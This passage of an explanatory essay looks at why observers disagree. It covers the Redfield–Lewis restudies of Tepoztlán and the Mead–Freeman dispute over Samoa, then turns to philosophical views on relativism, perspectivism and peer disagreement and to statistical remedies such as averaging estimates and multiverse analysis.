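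| | Years | Place | Main sources | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redfield | 1926–27 | Tepoztlán | Eight months of his own observation | What gave village life its meaning |
| Lewis | From 1943 | Tepoztlán | Himself and assistants, one of whom lived with a village family | What made villagers suffer |
| Mead | 1925–26 | Mainly Ta'ū, a small island in American Samoa | Adolescent girls | Whether adolescence has to be stormy |
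| Freeman | 1940–43, 1965–68 and 1981 | Mainly Western Samoa | Chiefs, police files and court records | Whether Mead was right |

### Contentment and distrust in Tepoztlán

Redfield portrayed a contented village with a rich ceremonial life. Lewis described its people as poor, often ill, and jealous and mistrustful of their neighbours. McGoodwin (1978), in *No Matter How We Asked Them, They Convinced Us That They Suffer*, calls the two pictures "practically opposite". Yet Lewis said that he had confirmed most of Redfield's descriptive facts, and that their accounts differed in small details and in the general impression they gave.

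Sources differ even on Lewis's motives. Aceves Lozano (1994) writes in *Oscar Lewis y su aporte al enfoque de las historias de vida* that Lewis arrived in Mexico at 29 looking for an argument. But in a 1948 letter, Lewis told Redfield that he had planned his work as a supplement to Redfield's and had not foreseen their differences. Stocking and Redfield (1989) describe the letter in *Ideal Types and Aging Glands*, which the historian George Stocking compiled from Redfield's papers.

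Redfield replied that he had encountered no hostility in the village. He wondered whether he had just met welcoming, talkative people, or whether the mood had changed in twenty-two years. He and his wife also suspected that the assistant who lived with the village family knew too little about other ways of life to notice what mattered in this one. By 1954 he had several explanations for the differing accounts: the two men had asked different questions, the village had changed, methods had improved, and the investigators had different personalities. Lewis partly agreed. He wrote that he had asked what made the villagers unhappy because he thought Redfield had already found out what made them happy.

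Much of the contradiction disappears once we separate Redfield's question from Lewis's, since a villager can love the fiestas and distrust his neighbor. But the two accounts still disagree about how people generally treated one another. Lewis thought that villagers distrusted each other in most of their dealings, which a reader would not guess from Redfield's book. The years between the two studies do not fully explain the difference, because Lewis reported that the village already had violent political factions in the 1920s. Redfield's question explains why he wrote little about these factions, but his book would still mislead a reader who took it for a picture of the whole village.

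### What Mead and Freeman disagreed about

Mead's *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) described girls who grew up without the turmoil that Americans expected of adolescence, in a society fairly relaxed about sex before marriage. She concluded that culture, rather than the biology of puberty, produced the turmoil in America. Freeman's 1983 book, published five years after Mead died, described a strict and often violent society that prized virginity. McDowell noted in a review that Freeman's first aim was to refute Mead's "negative instance", because a single society without adolescent stress would show that such stress is not universal.

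Mead's and Freeman's figures conflict much less than their conclusions. Shankman (2009), in *The Trashing of Margaret Mead*, compared their data on premarital sex. In both sets, most of the girls were virgins, but a majority had had sexual intercourse by late adolescence. Mead gave more weight to what people did, and Freeman to what they said was right. American high school students showed the same gap between behaviour and stated values. In a 2003 poll, 92 per cent of them said that virginity in high school was a good thing, although other surveys found that over 60 per cent of final-year students had already had sex. One visitor could have called those schools strict and another permissive without either inventing anything.

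Mead and Freeman did contradict each other about rape. Mead wrote that violent rape had occurred occasionally since Samoans first met white people. Freeman believed it was common and much older than that. He found several cases in the court records of American Samoa for the 1920s, but told Shankman that all of them came from the main island and none from the group of islands where Mead did most of her work. The records cannot show whether there was less rape there or whether victims did not report it, to protect their reputations and prospects of marriage.

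The records are much more useful on the question of whether Mead was hoaxed. Freeman came to believe that on 13 March 1926, on the island of Ofu, two Samoan women had fooled her with joking stories about their nights out. His evidence came from interviews with one of them, Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, who was 86 at the first interview. He published less than a page from over 140 handwritten pages. Shankman (2013), in *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead*, went through the rest and found that, when asked directly, Fa'apua'a had said that Mead did not question her about her own sexual conduct or that of adolescent girls. Another anthropologist, Martin Orans, had searched Mead's field notes and found no information from Fa'apua'a.

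Shankman was one of Freeman's main opponents, so his word alone would not settle this. But he published a transcript and two translations of the first interview, and Freeman left his papers to a university library where anyone can check them. Freeman's earlier work also counts against his later certainty. In a 1948 thesis, he described secret night visits to girls' houses as often consensual, much as Mead had, and called the institution of the ceremonial virgin "virtually defunct".

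### Heider's reasons why ethnographers disagree

Heider (1988), in *The Rashomon Effect*, took his title from a Japanese film in which several people give conflicting accounts of a killing. He listed four broad reasons why ethnographers, the anthropologists who describe a people's way of life from close observation, may disagree:

- One of them is wrong.
- They studied different cultures, or different groups within one culture.
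- They studied the same culture at different times.
- They looked at the same culture differently, because of their personalities, values, theories or research plans, or because one stayed longer, spoke the language better or got on better with people.

Differences in when and how the observers looked explain much of the disagreement about Tepoztlán, while all four reasons apply somewhere in the Samoan dispute. Heider thought that asking how each account came about was often more fruitful than asking who was right. This is good advice about the word "permissive" but poor advice about the alleged hoax, because Fa'apua'a either misled Mead about sex or did not.

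In *Revisits*, Burawoy gives a similar list but separates changes within a community from forces outside it. He finds that researchers who return to a site tend to settle on one explanation for any discrepancy. Mead did this when she discussed Tepoztlán, calling the two books "excellent statements about the temperaments of those two men" (quoted in Hammersley, 2014, *Reflections on the value of ethnographic re-studies*). She may have been right, but the men also visited the village in different decades.

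A restudy usually changes the observer, the year and the question together, so its results cannot show which change caused a disagreement with the original study. The disagreement could be attributed to the observers alone only if two anthropologists studied the same village in the same year and asked the same question.

### Relativism, perspectivism and criticism

Philosophers disagree about what such variation implies about truth. Suppose that in 1945 a government had offered Tepoztlán a shared well if at least half its households sent someone to dig. On a simple reading of Redfield, most would have sent someone, but on a simple reading of Lewis, each household would have suspected the others of shirking, and most would have stayed home.

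A relativist holds that a claim is true or false only relative to a framework of concepts and standards, and that no neutral standard can rank the frameworks. The best argument for this is that anyone who defends her standards has to rely on some standard. If she uses her own, she argues in a circle, and if she uses someone else's, she has no reason to accept the result. Relativism is plausible for claims about what is "permissive", since the word meant one thing to a New Yorker in the 1920s and another to a Samoan chief. It is much less plausible for the predictions about the well. Redfield and Lewis might have disagreed about what counts as a household, but once they had settled that, they could have counted who turned up. Calling both predictions true relative to their frameworks would not have changed whether the village got a well. Shankman likewise says that Samoa exists independently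 of any observer.

The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed perspectivism in 2006 as an alternative to relativism and to the idea that science describes the world as it is, independent of any point of view. He used the example of colour. People with ordinary colour vision and people with red-green colour blindness see the same apple differently. Each group learns something real about it, and neither is mistaken about how it looks to eyes like theirs. Michela Massimi has since developed the view. In their introduction to *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), Massimi and McCoy explain that perspectivists typically keep the ordinary idea that a true claim corresponds to how things are. They say that perspective shapes people's knowledge of the facts but not the facts themselves.

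This fits the two books on Tepoztlán well. Redfield's model may be true of feast days and Lewis's of quarrels over land. But neither model shows the government whether a well is more like a feast day or a land quarrel, and the two predictions cannot both come true. A perspectivist can say that whichever model gave the wrong prediction was used outside its proper range. She has to state that range beforehand, though, because if she does so only after the diggers have failed to appear, no result could ever count against a model.

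Redfield's defence of his idea of a "folk society", an isolated community where everyone knows everyone, shows what happens without such a statement. He said that the idea was an imagined extreme for raising questions, and that it made no assertions. Lewis's objections, he wrote, amounted to "blaming the parlor lamp for not cooking the soup". This defence protects the idea from refutation, but it also means the idea alone gives no reason to expect anyone to dig. Massimi and McCoy acknowledge that several models of the same thing can conflict, and think philosophers should judge case by case whether they can be integrated.

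Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism. In her view, evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. Archaeologists, for instance, have taken chipped stones as evidence that men's hunting drove human evolution or that women's gathering did, depending on who they assumed had used the stones. People are unlikely to notice an assumption that all their colleagues share. A community is therefore more objective if it has public forums for criticism, its members change their views in response and share some standards, and no group can use its power to silence another. This view is appealing because it does not require unbiased individuals, who may not exist.

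For the well, critics could have made Redfield and Lewis say how many households they expected, agree on how to count them, and revise their accounts afterwards. This is more useful than what the other two positions offer, but it works only if somebody builds the well. Otherwise, criticism may never rule out either account.

The two restudies also show how much the quality of criticism can vary. Redfield privately described Lewis as "probably not a man of first rank", but he supported Lewis's research, answered his objections and praised his book on its jacket for correcting Redfield's errors. Freeman, according to Shankman, threatened to sue critics and destroy their careers. Other researchers could still use the archives to test his claim about the hoax, but only after it had circulated for more than twenty years. Many people outside anthropology still remember only that somebody proved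 Mead wrong.

### When pooling observers helps

If observers answer the same question with a number, anyone can combine their answers by averaging. The political scientist Scott Page has popularised an identity that shows how much this helps: the squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. If *t* is the true value, *c* the average estimate and *s* any one person's estimate, then

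(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*s* − *t*)² − average of (*s* − *c*)².

Suppose the true value is 14 and three people estimate 10, 16 and 22, which average 16.

| Estimate | Squared error (distance from 14) | Squared distance from the average (16) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 22 | 64 | 36 |
| Average | 28 | 24 |

The average estimate is 2 too high, so its squared error is 4, which is 28 minus 24. The identity always holds because each person's error is the error of the average plus that person's distance from the average. Distances above and below the average cancel out, leaving only the two squared terms. This rearranges the arithmetic used for the crowd-counters at the rally.

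The identity also implies that variation is sometimes a sign of unreliability. Because a square cannot be negative, the average squared error can never be smaller than the variance. If the three estimates are 10, 16 and 22, their average squared error is at least 24 whatever the true value is, so a typical estimate is off by about 5 or more. This holds only if the three people were estimating the same thing, so it does not apply to two anthropologists with different questions.

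Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If all three people had estimated 10 higher, at 20, 26 and 32, the variance would still be 24, but the average would be 12 too high. Its squared error would be 144, and the average squared error of the individual estimates would be 168. Nobody could tell from the spread among the estimates that their average was too high.

Adding someone who disagrees improves a group's average only if that person is not too inaccurate. If a fourth person joins the original three and says 40, the variance rises from 24 to 126, but the average squared error rises more, from 28 to 190. By the identity, the squared error of the average therefore rises from 4 to 64. The average also does not always beat the best member. In the original group, the person who said 16 did exactly as well as the average.

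Pooling accounts helps most when observers leave out different things. The two election analysts, one following factory closures and the other new arrivals, were each wrong in 24 of 100 districts but never in the same one. If a swing counts as 1 and no swing as 0, each analyst has an average squared error of 0.24. In the 48 districts where they disagree, their predictions average 0.5, giving a squared error of 0.25, and in the other 52 both are right. Averaging their predictions therefore cuts the error to 0.12, compared with about 0.15 if their mistakes had been unrelated.

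Researchers who share a background may offer much less of this benefit. In an article for *City Journal*, Breznau and Borjas report that half of the researchers in the immigration study wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. They advise readers to look at results from many teams rather than one, but warn that a consensus can be biased when most scientists feel the same way about an issue. Other sociologists dispute their evidence that opinions affected the results. If opinions did affect them, adding another fifty teams with similar views would have made the average more precise but no more accurate.

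### Remedies for researchers

One remedy is to analyse the data in every defensible way and publish all the results. The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues called this a multiverse analysis in 2016. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson used a similar method to test a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Fewer than 3 per cent of the 1,728 reasonable analyses they identified gave a statistically significant result. By contrast, nearly all the analyses they tried supported another finding, that American employers respond less often to applicants with distinctively Black names.

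A multiverse analysis shows readers how far a result depends on one researcher's choices. But someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible, and the two sides in the dispute over researchers' politics could not agree on that. Many of the analyses can also make the same mistake, so the share of significant results is not the probability that a claim is true.

Researchers can also state exactly what quantity they are trying to estimate. The sociologists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart recommended in 2021 that every quantitative study specify, before choosing a statistical method, the quantity of interest for each person or place and the population over which it will be averaged. Instead of asking "Was Samoa permissive?", a researcher following this advice might ask "What share of unmarried women aged 18 and 19 on Ta'ū in 1925 had ever had sexual intercourse?" Mead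 and Freeman might not have disagreed much about the answer. Such precision makes clear whether two teams disagree or have answered different questions, though it does not guarantee agreement, as the 146 teams that studied DACA showed.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study or analyse data together. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth or so of people, but kept rising for most others. The earlier survey had missed the rise because it measured degrees of unhappiness well but degrees of happiness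 poorly.

Breznau and Borjas present their own work as a collaboration between opponents. Borjas doubted the immigration study's finding on ideology and could test it because Breznau and his colleagues had posted their data. The two then wrote a paper together, though it did not end the dispute. Such collaborations are still rare. People who agree to one are probably more willing than most to change their minds, so their successes may not show what would happen if stubborn opponents tried it.

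### Whether to move towards someone who disagrees

Someone arguing about a crash over dinner has to decide, without being able to run a multiverse analysis, whether to change her mind because someone who knows as much as she does disagrees. Philosophers call the other person an epistemic peer, meaning someone who has equally good evidence and is equally likely to judge it correctly.

David Christensen argued in 2007 that an observer should revise her view when someone equally reliable disagrees with her. In his example, two friends work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is equally confident that it is $45. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. Until they check with a calculator, each should think the other's answer about as likely as her own.

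Adam Elga defended a more general version, the equal weight view, in the same year. Under this view, a person should consider how likely she would have thought she was to be right if she had known beforehand that she and this friend would disagree. If the friend is a peer, the probability is one half, and the disagreement itself gives her no reason to change it. Suppose she instead gave herself a 70 per cent chance of being right each time. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy, and would conclude that she was the better judge without having checked a single answer. Elga considered this absurd.

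Thomas Kelly replied that the equal weight view gives too much weight to opinions and too little to the evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20 per cent likely. One person reads it correctly and says 20 per cent, while the other misreads it and says 80. The equal weight view moves both to 50, even though one of them reasoned well. If both had misread it, at 70 and 90 per cent, they would meet at 80 and seem fully reasonable, despite what the evidence supports. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, and that in a case like the restaurant bill it may be most of the evidence. But he thinks that what a person should believe also depends on the original evidence.

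Christensen can accept part of this, because moving towards a peer corrects for one source of error without guaranteeing that the result is right. Kelly's view is also hard to apply. The person who misread the evidence thinks he read it correctly, so telling people to stand by good reasoning will encourage both people to hold firm. Naive realism, the tendency to assume that one sees things as they are, makes this worse. When two people with a shared record of past success disagree about a sum, which has a right answer, Christensen and Elga seem to have the better argument.

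Disagreement with a peer is a good reason to become less confident, but a better reason to find out what the peer has noticed, because averaging the predictions of rival models can waste information. If the two election analysts had averaged their forecasts for the eleventh district, they would have given a 60 per cent chance of a swing. If each had asked what the other was looking at, they could have found the rule that either cause is enough for a swing, which predicts one there.

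Elga did not think his view requires people to give up their convictions about politics and morality. He imagined two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as what makes something a person and where moral rules come from. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these related questions, so she does not consider Beth equally likely to be right about abortion. She also cannot set those questions aside when judging Beth's reliability, because too little would remain to judge by. Since Ann does not count Beth as a peer, the equal weight view does not require her to move halfway toward Beth's view.

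The banker and the trade unionist are in a similar position. They disagree about why the crash happened, and also about whether markets usually price shares correctly, whether bankers take too many risks and whether rescues encourage them to. Each can therefore discount the other's judgement without breaking Elga's rule. This explains how reasonable people can go on disagreeing, but a partisan who has adopted a set of opinions from his party can use the same reasoning to dismiss anyone who holds the opposite set.

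Elga's point is weaker when the two people have track records on questions outside the disputed cluster, or records that both accept. If over the past ten years the unionist had predicted in writing which firms would fail, and had been right as often as the banker, the banker would have a reason to take him seriously that did not depend on who was right about the crash.
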